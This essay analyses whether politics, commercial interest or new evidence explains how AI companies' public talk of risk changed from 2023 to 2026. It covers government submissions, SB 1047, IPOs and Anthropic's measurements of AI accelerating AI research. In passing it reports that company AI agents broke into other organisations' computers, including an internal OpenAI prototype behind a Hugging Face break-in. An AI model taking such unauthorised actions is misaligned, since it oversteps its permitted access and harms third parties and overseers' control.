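Politics could explain the change because the US government has so much power to help or harm AI companies. It decides who may buy advanced chips, how fast a data centre gets its power line, and which models federal agencies use. In 2026, displeased with Anthropic, it ordered agencies to drop the company's products and later froze its most powerful models. In 2025 the administration wanted to hear about beating China, and Vance had just told the Paris summit that nobody would win by worrying about safety. A company that wanted electricity, contracts or relief from state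 laws therefore had good reason to present them as ways to win. If politics fully explains the change, what companies say about risk depends on what the government wants to hear and reveals little about what executives believe.

### What the companies told the White House

In February 2025 the White House asked the public how an AI Action Plan could "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome rules from hampering private companies. NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, collected 10,068 responses. Because the request asked about dominance, a company's use of the word is weak evidence of its beliefs. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found that energy, export controls and federal pre-emption (a federal law that overrides state laws) recurred in answers from companies, think tanks and civil society groups. The differences between companies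 are more informative, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered the same question for the same reader within eight days of each other.

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, put the rivalry with China first. He opened with a quotation from Trump and warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". He counted 781 AI bills in the states that year and argued that they helped China because states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones. He wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily with a federal office to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models, and gave California's SB 1047 as an example of such rules.

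Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) criticized talk of danger most strongly. "For too long, AI policymaking has paid disproportionate attention to the risks", Google wrote, and it credited the new administration with starting to change this. But it also recommended keeping the Biden-era guidelines that restrict how national security agencies use AI.

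Anthropic (2025) also used the language of dominance, but much of its answer was about danger. It expected AI as capable as Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or 2027. It reported that its newest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had made "concerning improvements" in supporting parts of biological weapons development. It asked the government to preserve the AI Safety Institute, a testing body set up under Biden.

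The answers on export controls refer to a rule from Biden's last week in office, which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy advanced American chips.

| | OpenAI, 13 March | Google, 13 March | Anthropic, 6 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The American lead is narrow and shrinking | A "global AI competition"; foreign patents, some of them Chinese, could obstruct American companies | China is building powerful models with military uses |
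| State AI laws | Override those on frontier model security | Override those on frontier models | No position |
| Export controls | Keep the tiers, admit more countries to the top one, end limits on how much computing power each can buy | Make them "balanced"; the tier rule burdens American cloud companies | Tighten them, cover the H20 chip made for China, reduce purchases that need no review |
| Severe risk | Voluntary cooperation on cyberattacks and weapons | Standards for national security risks, written with industry | Government testing; compulsory tests for developers if evidence shows a critical danger |

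The request made the White House's view of state laws fairly clear, and no company defended those laws. Anthropic's silence suggests the political climate affected its response, because three months later Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. The companies disagreed openly about export controls, on which the request did not indicate what answer the White House wanted.

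Two omissions are the best evidence that the companies tailored what they wrote to their reader. On 11 February, Amodei had listed loss of control among the dangers that the next summit should discuss. Anthropic's submission 23 days later did not name it, and came closest in requesting a study of the security needed to keep "sufficient control" over AI agents. Lehane repeated the claim from Altman's *Three Observations* that the cost of using AI falls about tenfold every year, but left out Altman's admission in the same post that safety would probably require some unpopular limits. It is very unlikely that either company changed its mind about the danger in a month.

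Anthropic changed its wording more than its requests. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the administration's July 2025 plan, welcomed much of the plan but still asked for strict export controls and for standards requiring developers to disclose more.

Meta's language had begun to change earlier. In March 2024, Meta told Biden's Commerce Department that open models could help countries reach the United Nations' development goals and close inequality gaps (Meta, 2024). That November, in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, Clegg (2024) announced that Meta was offering Llama to American agencies and contractors working on national security. He wrote that open models would help establish the United States in "the global race for AI leadership". He published this the day before the presidential election, so Meta chose its new emphasis without knowing who would win.

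### Did the companies follow Washington or lead it?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) used the submissions as evidence of what he calls the Regulation Sacrifice, the belief that a country should drop safety rules to outrun its rival and deal with the consequences once it has won. He rejects the three assumptions he says this belief depends on: that a lead lasts, that rules seriously slow innovation, and that the extra speed does more for national security than oversight would. Against the first, he points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

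If Abiri is right, the companies gave a poor reason for light regulation, but that does not explain why they gave it. He thinks companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want simple stories, so each encourages the other. If so, the companies were partly creating the political climate they seemed to be adapting to. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 while Biden was president, and its submission gave the new administration a patriotic argument for a position OpenAI already held.

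Abiri is less convincing when he treats the three companies as if they all said the same thing. He quotes Anthropic as urging the government to remove "barriers to rapid AI deployment". Anthropic's sentence continues "at the federal agencies", so the company was asking the government to adopt AI faster, not for lighter rules on developers. Anthropic was also the only one of the three to propose compulsory tests, provided the evidence justified them.

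### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. American politicians had talked about a race with China for years, and they could now point to a Chinese product.

Lehane conceded that R1 was at best on a par with several American models, but said it showed how close the competition had become. He used it to argue for pre-emption and for the right to train on copyrighted material. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American ones could not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over". Anthropic had tested R1 and found that it answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 itself posed that kind of danger, but argued that the government should be able to examine any future model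 quickly, wherever it came from.

OpenAI cited R1 when it asked for fewer rules, and Anthropic cited it when it asked for more testing. Neither request was new. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 five months before R1 appeared, and Amodei had already argued in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should keep advanced chips from their adversaries. R1 probably made both companies more persuasive in Washington, but it does not explain why their requests were so different.

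### What began before the election

Much of the turn towards opportunity and rivalry came before Trump's re-election in November 2024, which suggests that his return did not cause all of it. Altman wrote about democratic and authoritarian AI in July 2024 and about prosperity in September. Pichai told the United Nations about a once-in-a-generation opportunity that same month. Pérez-Urbina dates the general rise in enthusiasm among AI leaders to the period after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

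Talk of a race with China is older still. Abiri cites the notes Zuckerberg prepared for Senate testimony in 2018, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In July 2023 Amodei warned senators of grave threats from AI but also argued that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. Democrats made the same argument, and Biden said in his farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. A company could therefore stress rivalry with China without siding with either party.

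Political motives could still explain a change made before the election. In the summer of 2024, when nobody knew who would win, a prudent company would have looked for language that suited either outcome. But if companies can adapt to governments that do not exist yet, the political explanation fits a change at almost any date. It needs another test, such as whether it predicts which companies would change. All six came under the new government on the same day, yet Anthropic kept warning about risk, and Musk, the closest of the leaders to Trump, kept talking about the risk of extinction.

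Politics better explains the statements that followed the inauguration. Within four months, Google had dropped its list of forbidden uses and complained that risk was getting too much attention, and Altman had said that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. The new administration probably did not start the shift, but it made companies willing to publicly dismiss the caution that some of them had recently advocated.

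### Contradicting the president

In September 2026 several leaders contradicted the president. After Amodei's call for a slower pace, Trump wrote on social media of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres. He called the alarm a "hoax" and said a slowdown would only benefit China, according to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail. Business Today reports that he used both phrases in a telephone call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang. A headline on its page applies "hoax" to the backlash against data centres, so Trump may have been dismissing local protests as much as fears of extinction. He was clearer about the pace, telling reporters in Ireland that "whoever wins AI wins".

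Altman, Nadella and Hassabis supported a slower pace, whereas companies that simply echoed the White House would probably have kept quiet. Amodei had asked for a slower pace after the government had punished his company twice that year. Zuckerberg refused to join them, which matched the president's view but also what Zuckerberg himself had been writing since 2024.

Even so, these leaders may have risked little by contradicting Trump. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, replied that companies with dangerous unreleased models should slow down by themselves instead of asking the government to intervene. His argument has some force, because a company can safely request a law that the president will never sign. It is weaker against OpenAI, which had already paused some of its training and was about to do so again.

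AI companies also had voters and Congress to consider. Many voters disliked data centres and distrusted AI, and the industry's political groups had noticed. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays The Intercept's analysis of campaign filings. The two biggest networks of AI super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, put $50.7 million into the year's primaries and then largely stopped. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Executives who asked for safety rules that September may have been responding to public opinion or preparing for the next Congress. But OpenAI had raised the possibility of a slowdown in November 2025, a year before the vote, when it had much less reason to expect a friendlier Congress.

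### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

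The signatories disagreed about the pace of AI development, but they could all sign a document about how each company polices itself. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence of what any of them thought about slowing down, as were the signatures on Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023. Companies signed the safety pledges that two very different presidents asked them to sign, as the political explanation would predict.

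The president also changed his position. About two weeks after dismissing the alarm, he presided over a safety agreement. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that by 9 October he had also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The companies' warnings, the hacking incidents and the approaching election could all have influenced him. Whichever mattered most, the influence did not run only from the White House to the companies.

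### After the midterms

On 3 November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, called it a "paradigm-shifting moment" for AI policy. AI's effect on the result is less certain. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), relaying Politico, reported that AI and data centres were a decisive or central factor for 56% of voters polled. A question that combines AI with data centres will also capture anger about electricity bills. Days before the election, HR NEWS had reported that voters did not yet rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes.

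The essays by Amodei and by Altman and Brockman came out 27 days after the vote. The Business Times reported that the victories had made safety legislation more likely. Amodei addressed his five principles to lawmakers and endorsed three bills on technology exports, including an 18-month ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. Lawmakers were trying to add these to a defence bill that had to pass before the end of the year. OpenAI backed the export bills too. The essays and endorsements look like lobbying at a favourable moment.

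The election explains the timing of the essays better than it explains most of their content. Amodei had already asked in June for a power to block dangerous models, and OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules on 9 September. In early October Hashim and Irwin thought a Democratic victory increasingly likely, so both companies had time to prepare for one. Two days before the election, Axios reported on OpenAI's post-election policy plans and expected Washington to be harsher on the industry. OpenAI's cap on AI's abilities relative to people's was new in November, and the election may have encouraged it.

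The vote also did not leave the companies with a single set of political demands to meet. Trump remained president and had threatened to veto any AI bill he disagreed with, according to *大型科技公司不应单方面决定公众将承担哪些人工智能风险*, the Chinese edition of a Business Times column. The winning Democrats wanted different things from one another. The English version, *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, reports that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed supported a 50% public stake in the largest AI companies. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wanted a moratorium on building data centres until new legal protections were in place. A company might prefer audits and a waiting period between models to either of these proposals. Executives could sincerely fear loss of control and still propose safety rules partly to head off measures they would like less.

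### What would settle the question

Public statements alone can't show whether AI leaders believed what they said or were adapting to the political climate, so campaign money is a useful check. ynet reports that Anthropic gave about $40 million to groups linked to Public First, a network that supports regulation. The donations match what Amodei was saying and cost far more than publishing an essay. Brockman's record is harder to interpret. He and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to the filings that HR NEWS describes. The group launched in August 2025 with a strategy of punishing candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules. (ynet lists OpenAI as a founder, but the named donors include Brockman and not the company.) In November 2026 Brockman signed an essay calling for limits on superintelligence. The essay will look tactical if later filings show that he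 kept funding opponents of regulation, but if he stopped, he may have changed his mind.

Lobbying reports would be of limited help, because companies must disclose every quarter how much they spent and which bills they lobbied on, but not which side they took. The amendments their lobbyists sent to congressional staff would be much better evidence, especially if a company privately tried to weaken a rule that its chief executive had publicly requested.

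Internal documents would be better evidence. The public knows what Zuckerberg planned to say about China in 2018 only because a photographer captured his notes. Earlier drafts of the March 2025 submissions could show whether someone at Anthropic removed a passage on loss of control, and why. Lawsuits or congressional investigations might produce the companies' private assessments of danger from before and after January 2025. If those assessments stayed the same while the public warnings faded, the companies were adapting their speech to the government, but if they also became less severe, something other than the president had persuaded the executives.

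## Did commercial interest drive the change?

AI companies depend on customers and investors as well as on the government, and commercial interest could lead them to talk about risk either more or less. Warnings might help business by advertising the power of the product, distracting from harm it already does, and inviting rules that only large companies can meet. Or they might hurt business by frightening customers, investors and lawmakers. Someone who switches between these accounts can explain any behavior, treating a loud warning as advertising and silence as prudence. However, the two accounts lead to different predictions about who will warn, which laws companies will support, and how their leaders will talk before selling shares to the public.

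### The argument that warnings sell

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". He says this makes present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who built the technology can control it. He contrasts AI executives with the heads of several American cigarette companies, who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. He also points out that none of the executives who signed the 2023 pause letter paused.

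Kayser-Bril's main evidence is from Brussels. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and seconds later praised the companies' voluntary commitments in the United States. He adds that she then pushed for a weaker AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. But the EU adopted the Act in 2024, including rules on deepfakes and on AI used in hiring, and the Commission did not formally propose loosening it until November 2025. By then most of the companies were talking about opportunity, so fear of extinction probably does not explain the proposal.

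Others see the warnings as a boast. The State of AI's *AI Companies Spent Three Years Selling Fear* (2026), an article on a trade site, calls the commercial benefit an "apocalypse premium", since a product that could end the world can presumably also do anyone's job. An honest warning would have the same benefit, because a scientist who believes that AI could kill everyone has to say that it is powerful. The benefit therefore doesn't show whether the speaker is sincere.

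If warnings about AI's dangers helped sell it, the companies with the most to sell should have joined in. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* reviewed public statements by the leaders of the largest technology companies in late 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms. Musk was the only current leader who had explicitly called AI a threat to humanity's existence. Zuckerberg had described fears of an AI takeover as "more hysterical" than valid, Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called them overhyped, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven.

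The article also repeats a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with it. If the story is accurate, at least one chief executive thought such warnings were bad for business nearly a decade before the extinction statement.

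This is a good reply to anyone who blames the whole industry, but a weaker defense of OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023 those two young companies had to convince investors and engineers that they were building something enormous, while Google and Meta already had huge revenues and reputations to protect, so a warning that could help a start-up raise money could hurt an established firm. Obsolete allows for this, noting that if the AI companies ever needed doomsday fears to attract investors, they no longer did by 2024, and that Altman and Amodei both became more optimistic as their companies grew.

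### Do warnings distract from present harms?

Most people who make the distraction argument state it in a sentence or two. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it step by step. They start with four supposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- it increases hype and investment;
- it lets executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation;
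- it lets companies turn public discussion towards the future;
- it leads politicians to legislate for dangers that do not exist yet.

The next assumption in the argument is that these effects draw attention away from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues considered whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

They found little support for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply. Executives also dominate policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, where they usually play danger down. In July 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop its staff from reporting safety risks to regulators, which would be odd for a company that profits from alarm. California's governor,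 Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

The paper shows convincingly that present harms did not disappear from view. This is weaker evidence about motive, because a company can try to distract people and fail. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that a regulator who spends effort on one kind of danger has less for another. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from the side it defends.

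The complaint returned in September 2026, when Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that people were discussing existential risk again while neglecting dangers that already exist, such as AI systems that help armies kill. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), which carried the report, also lists data centres, surveillance and hacking among subjects the companies would rather avoid. The criticism fits Anthropic less well, because it had gone to court that year over surveillance and autonomous weapons, which are present harms, and lost government business over the dispute.

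### SB 1047, a law with real costs

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill about the dangers the companies had described. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer whose lack of reasonable care led its model to cause mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

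Obsolete notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all "came out hard against" the bill. The positions of the five main participants were as follows.

| | Position by late August 2024 | Stated reason | Interest at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Against | It would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California; frontier AI is a matter for the federal government | New duties and lawsuits for the market leader |
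| Google | Against | It would make California a worse place to develop AI | New duties and lawsuits |
| Meta | Against | It would discourage developers from releasing open models | Liability for what others did with Llama |
| Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh costs, after amendments | Penalties for bad outcomes work better than detailed rules in advance | New duties, many of them already in its own policy |
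| Musk | In favour | Governments should regulate any product that might endanger the public | New duties for xAI, but also for the rivals ahead of it |

The theory of regulatory capture has difficulty explaining the response to SB 1047. The bill would have applied only to developers that could spend $100 million on one model, and most of the largest ones fought it. A defender of the theory could reply that they fought it because it would have burdened them and left start-ups alone, whereas licences for everyone would have kept small competitors out. But the defender would then have to accept that the companies did not want costly rules for themselves, which is what the rival account predicts.

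OpenAI's stated reason was respectable, since fifty different state laws could be worse than one federal law. Wiener replied that the bill applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, so leaving the state would not help. Altman's second Senate hearing, nine months later, undermines OpenAI's reason more. He could have asked for federal safety rules but instead warned against requiring approval. In hindsight, OpenAI seems to have preferred federal rules at least partly because it wanted fewer rules.

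Anthropic's and Musk's positions can be explained in more than one way. Anthropic had won changes that narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred, and a law resembling its own scaling policy would have burdened it less than its rivals. Musk was trying to catch up with the leaders and would have lost little if they slowed down. Still, both backed a bill that would have applied to their own companies when they could have kept quiet. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he worried about the burden on companies in a competitive field and thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

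### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks replied to Jack Clark's essay by writing on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were damaging start-ups. Anthropic had recently endorsed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and is milder than its predecessor, SB 1047. Yann LeCun has made similar accusations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers*, a June 2026 AFP report in The Star.

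Amodei replied a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no commercial sense, and that the company had supported an exemption in SB 53 for developers with less than $500 million in annual revenue. His reply addresses the claim about start-ups but not larger competitors. A company known for caution might also win business from banks or hospitals even if the rules treated everyone alike.

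Amodei's later proposals also allow a more exact test of Sacks's accusation, because a rule designed for regulatory capture should hurt competitors more than it hurts Anthropic. Stricter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would do that, since they mainly hold back Chinese developers. The proposed waiting period between models would not, because it would restrict whichever company has the strongest models, and by autumn 2026 even Musk thought that was Anthropic. The accusation is therefore most plausible for the China policies, and on China the Trump administration itself tended to talk of a race.

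Campaign spending, like the response to SB 1047, suggests that large developers did not generally want regulation as a barrier against newcomers. If they had, they should have funded campaigns for it together. But Anthropic and Greg Brockman financed opposing groups, and Meta set up its own committees in 2025 to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

Anthropic's donations are weaker evidence of conviction than their size suggests. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* puts the company's revenue for its latest reported quarter at $16.96 billion. At that rate, Anthropic takes in the roughly $40 million it gave in a little over five hours.

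### Did bankers ask for softer language?

The two companies announced in early June 2026 that they had filed preliminary papers for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on a stock exchange. If warnings about risk cost the companies money, their leaders would be expected to stop giving them at this point. A story soon circulated that their bankers had asked them to stop.

The evidence that bankers wanted the fear toned down is weak. The State of AI said so in a headline, but the article itself referred to "more sober investors", who had supposedly made the request off the record, and credited the claim to Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University. The claim may come from a podcast that Newport recorded in May. According to a machine-made summary on the website Summify, he reasoned that Wall Street was "likely" advising the companies to stop terrifying potential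 investors. That is a guess about what financiers would say, and neither account names a banker or an investor who said it.

Newport wanted the warnings to stop. *Dear AI Companies* accused the industry of "doom trolling" and compared Anthropic's *When AI Builds Itself* to a carmaker announcing that its trucks might burst into flames. *When AI Builds Itself* came out the same month as the IPO filing, but it was no softer than Anthropic's earlier publications. The essays that Amodei, Altman and Pachocki published that month also asked for new controls on AI. The Star described Anthropic and OpenAI as sharpening their warnings.

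Gary Marcus, the scientist who had testified beside Altman in 2023, thought the talk of a slowdown looked like "pre-IPO marketing, in an effort to address public backlash". This differs from the claim that fear sells. On his account, a company's promise to be careful reassures the public, and its warning of danger gives that promise its value. The promises did not visibly slow sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* noted that Anthropic had raised usage limits for its coding tool by 50% until mid-July, and that OpenAI was giving business customers two free months of its own coding tool.

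### What investors made of the warnings

Some investors welcomed the companies' talk of risk. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), published two days before Amodei called for a slower pace, explains why. If AI makes cyberattacks much more dangerous, companies and governments that once had a choice about buying AI will need it to defend themselves. One person Axios interviewed said that this was what a company wants during an "IPO roadshow", the meetings where it pitches its shares to investors. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that others feared so much talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the companies and dilute everyone else's.

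The compulsory-purchase argument works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control, because customers cannot buy a product that protects them from loss of control. A company guided only by sales would therefore talk a lot about hackers and very little about AI systems that escape correction, but the companies' 2026 essays discussed both at length.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares in September, so investors could not push down their share prices for asking to slow the industry. Anthropic's offering was the first direct measure of investors' reaction. Its prospectus, the disclosure document for buyers, was expected to list public hostility to AI as a key risk, Gizmodo reported, citing CNBC. Companies have a legal duty to disclose risks, so this is weak evidence of strategy. A more revealing passage states that each version of Claude directly accelerates the development of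 the next, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d’Anthropic se défend de vouloir “céder le libre arbitre humain”* (2026). Amodei had been citing the same process as a reason for alarm, but it also gives shareholders a reason to expect Anthropic to stay ahead.

Anthropic sold shares at $83 on 18 November, and they opened at $111.50 the next day. The offering raised $81.3 billion. In June, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which by then included xAI, had raised $75 billion (CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). These were the two largest share offerings in history, and leaders of both companies had publicly discussed human extinction.

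Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to make its models safe, and said it "will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). In a television interview, he compared AI's recent progress to a car that once did 60 miles an hour and could now do 200, and said Anthropic had chosen to drive it at 90 (Huamani (2026), *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). Even at 90, the car would be 50% faster than before, so investors may not have seen this restraint as much of a sacrifice.

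Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model and asked Congress for the power to halt dangerous ones. The shares rose about 7% when trading opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Based on the company's valuation at the offering price, that is a gain of roughly $260 billion. The rise suggests that the market did not dislike the company's caution.

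The essay probably did not cause most of the rise. MarketBeat lists two other pieces of good news, an analyst's higher estimate of Anthropic's revenue and the company's addition to an index that many funds have to copy, and counts the delay as bad news. Buyers may also have expected a six-week delay to matter little. The rise makes it hard to argue that this warning did much financial harm, but it does not prove that warnings are good for business.

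The opinions of people other than investors also had commercial value. Several prominent safety researchers had recently broken with Anthropic, Nolan reports, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it listed. Amodei says that responsible practices help him recruit. A company that competes for a few thousand specialists, many of whom fear the technology, has a business reason to show them that it shares their fear.

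### Softer talk about jobs

The warnings did fade on one subject, job losses. Gizmodo's *The CEOs are No Longer (Publicly) Threatening to Replace Humans With AI* compares older and newer statements. Altman told The Atlantic in 2023 that "jobs are definitely going to go away, full stop". In 2026 he told Reuters that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called in 2025 for honesty about who might lose their work. A year later he described some of the public conversation as irresponsible and said the industry had to explain why AI would be good for people.

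Suleyman told an audience at Davos in 2024 that AI models were "fundamentally labor-replacing tools". Early in 2026 he predicted that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. He then told The Verge that he had meant tasks, not jobs. His forecast did say "tasks", but it would probably still have worried most lawyers and accountants. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) reports that Amodei softened his line too, and connects the change with the coming share sales.

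Altman's explanation deserves some weight, because the losses he forecast had not arrived on schedule and people should revise forecasts that fail. But his colleagues changed their tone within a few months of one another, and Lehane objected to the effect of such talk, not its accuracy. Public opinion had become a business problem. A Quinnipiac poll in March 2026 found that 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, and NBC found that only 26% viewed it positively. People were also blocking data centres, which the companies needed in order to grow.

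Warnings about job losses are the most obviously bad for business, because the people who fear those losses are voters and often the employees whom the companies want to use their products. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that a bad pitch to consumers can still win over investors and large business customers, who may hear a forecast of lost jobs as a forecast of savings. Such warnings suit a company raising money privately better than one whose growth depends on local planning votes and a Congress facing election.

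### Which predictions held

Companies treated warnings about risk as bad for business when the warnings were tied to a binding law. In 2024 three of the richest developers opposed SB 1047, and in 2025 OpenAI came out against the approval requirements it had once proposed. The regulatory capture theory predicted that large companies would welcome such rules, but only Anthropic and Musk did so with any consistency. The view that warnings are bad for business also correctly predicted that companies would soften their talk about jobs.

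OpenAI and Anthropic described AI's dangers more urgently as they prepared to go public, and Anthropic's investors paid a record sum. This is what one would expect if the warnings were a sales tactic. But that doesn't easily explain why OpenAI shelved a finished model, why both companies delayed training runs, or why Amodei asked for limits that would bind Anthropic first. These steps would be an expensive way to advertise, though nobody outside the companies knows how much they cost.

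Commercial interest therefore explains the retreat from regulation in 2024 and 2025 better than it explains the return to warnings in 2026. Companies lost little by giving the 2026 warnings, because buyers kept coming. Warnings will be better evidence of conviction once a company has lost business by giving one. The Week's *Anthropic* quotes the columnist Parmy Olson, who recalls how Facebook kept invoking its mission after its 2012 listing while it found harmful new ways to keep people scrolling. In January Anthropic has to decide whether its next model is ready to train. A second delay after a bad quarter, with the share price falling and a competitor ahead, would be much harder to explain as salesmanship than the first.

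## Did new evidence change what the companies believed?

Political pressure and commercial interest can change what executives say without changing what they think, but new evidence may also have changed their views. Hundreds of millions of people used chatbots in 2024 and 2025 and no catastrophe followed, so the companies may have had good reason to relax. In 2026 AI began to do much of the work of building AI, and the companies' own agents broke into other organisations' computers, which may have given them good reason to worry again. If evidence explains the changes, statements should change after it arrives, and companies that face the same evidence should move in the same direction.

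### The case for reassurance

OpenAI gave the fullest argument for calm. In its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment*, it said it had once imagined AGI arriving in a single jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practise by treating weak models as if they were dangerous, which is how OpenAI said it had handled GPT-2 in 2019. By 2025 it expected a long series of gradually stronger systems, so developers could learn from how people used each one and make the next one safer. Altman took the same view of GPT-2 in *Our principles*.

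OpenAI's argument is partly sound. Millions of users find faults that a few dozen testers miss, and a fault does less harm if it is found in a weak model than in a strong one. People should also lose some confidence in a forecast when the harm it predicted does not arrive. But Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that the company was rewriting the history of GPT-2. He said it had released that model in stages and published what it learned along the way, so caution and gradual release had gone together. He also worried that, under the new account, anyone who saw a danger would have to prove it was imminent before the company acted.

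The calm of those years is also weak evidence about stronger systems, because the chatbots of 2024 could barely act on their own. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalled that people who judged AI by what it could do at the time saw something like a new consumer app or cryptocurrency. He cited the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Gradual release partly addresses this problem, but developers learn only about the models they release. The model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers had no chance to find its faults.

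The warnings of 2023 extended beyond 2024. Altman had written of a ten-year horizon, and Amodei had told senators that AI might help with biological attacks within two or three years. Two quiet years did not refute either of them, and what Anthropic told the White House about biological weapons in early 2025 already tended to support Amodei's warning. The good record of existing chatbots was a reason to regulate them lightly, but Altman's licensing scheme would have exempted weaker models anyway. That record does not explain why he turned against requiring approval for the most capable ones.

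### AI that helps to build AI

The evidence of 2026 was more specific. In June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark published measurements from inside Anthropic in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They distinguished carrying out research, at which Claude already matched or beat skilled people on well-specified experiments, from deciding what to research, at which it was still much weaker. Their main measurements, with the weaknesses that they mostly pointed out themselves, were these:

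| Measure | Earlier result | Later result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code each engineer adds per day | 2024 level | 8 times that level, spring 2026 | Counts lines, not their value |
| Making a small training program run faster | About 3 times faster, May 2025 | About 52 times faster, April 2026 | People fixed the goal; not a real training speed-up |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | Another copy of Claude judged success |
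| Proposing a better next step than the researcher | 51%, November 2025 model | 64%, April 2026 model | Used only moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

The last row is the best evidence about judgement, but also the most fragile. When Favaro and Clark repeated the test on moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. In a survey of 130 research staff, estimated output with Claude was about four times what it would have been without AI, but Favaro and Clark expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

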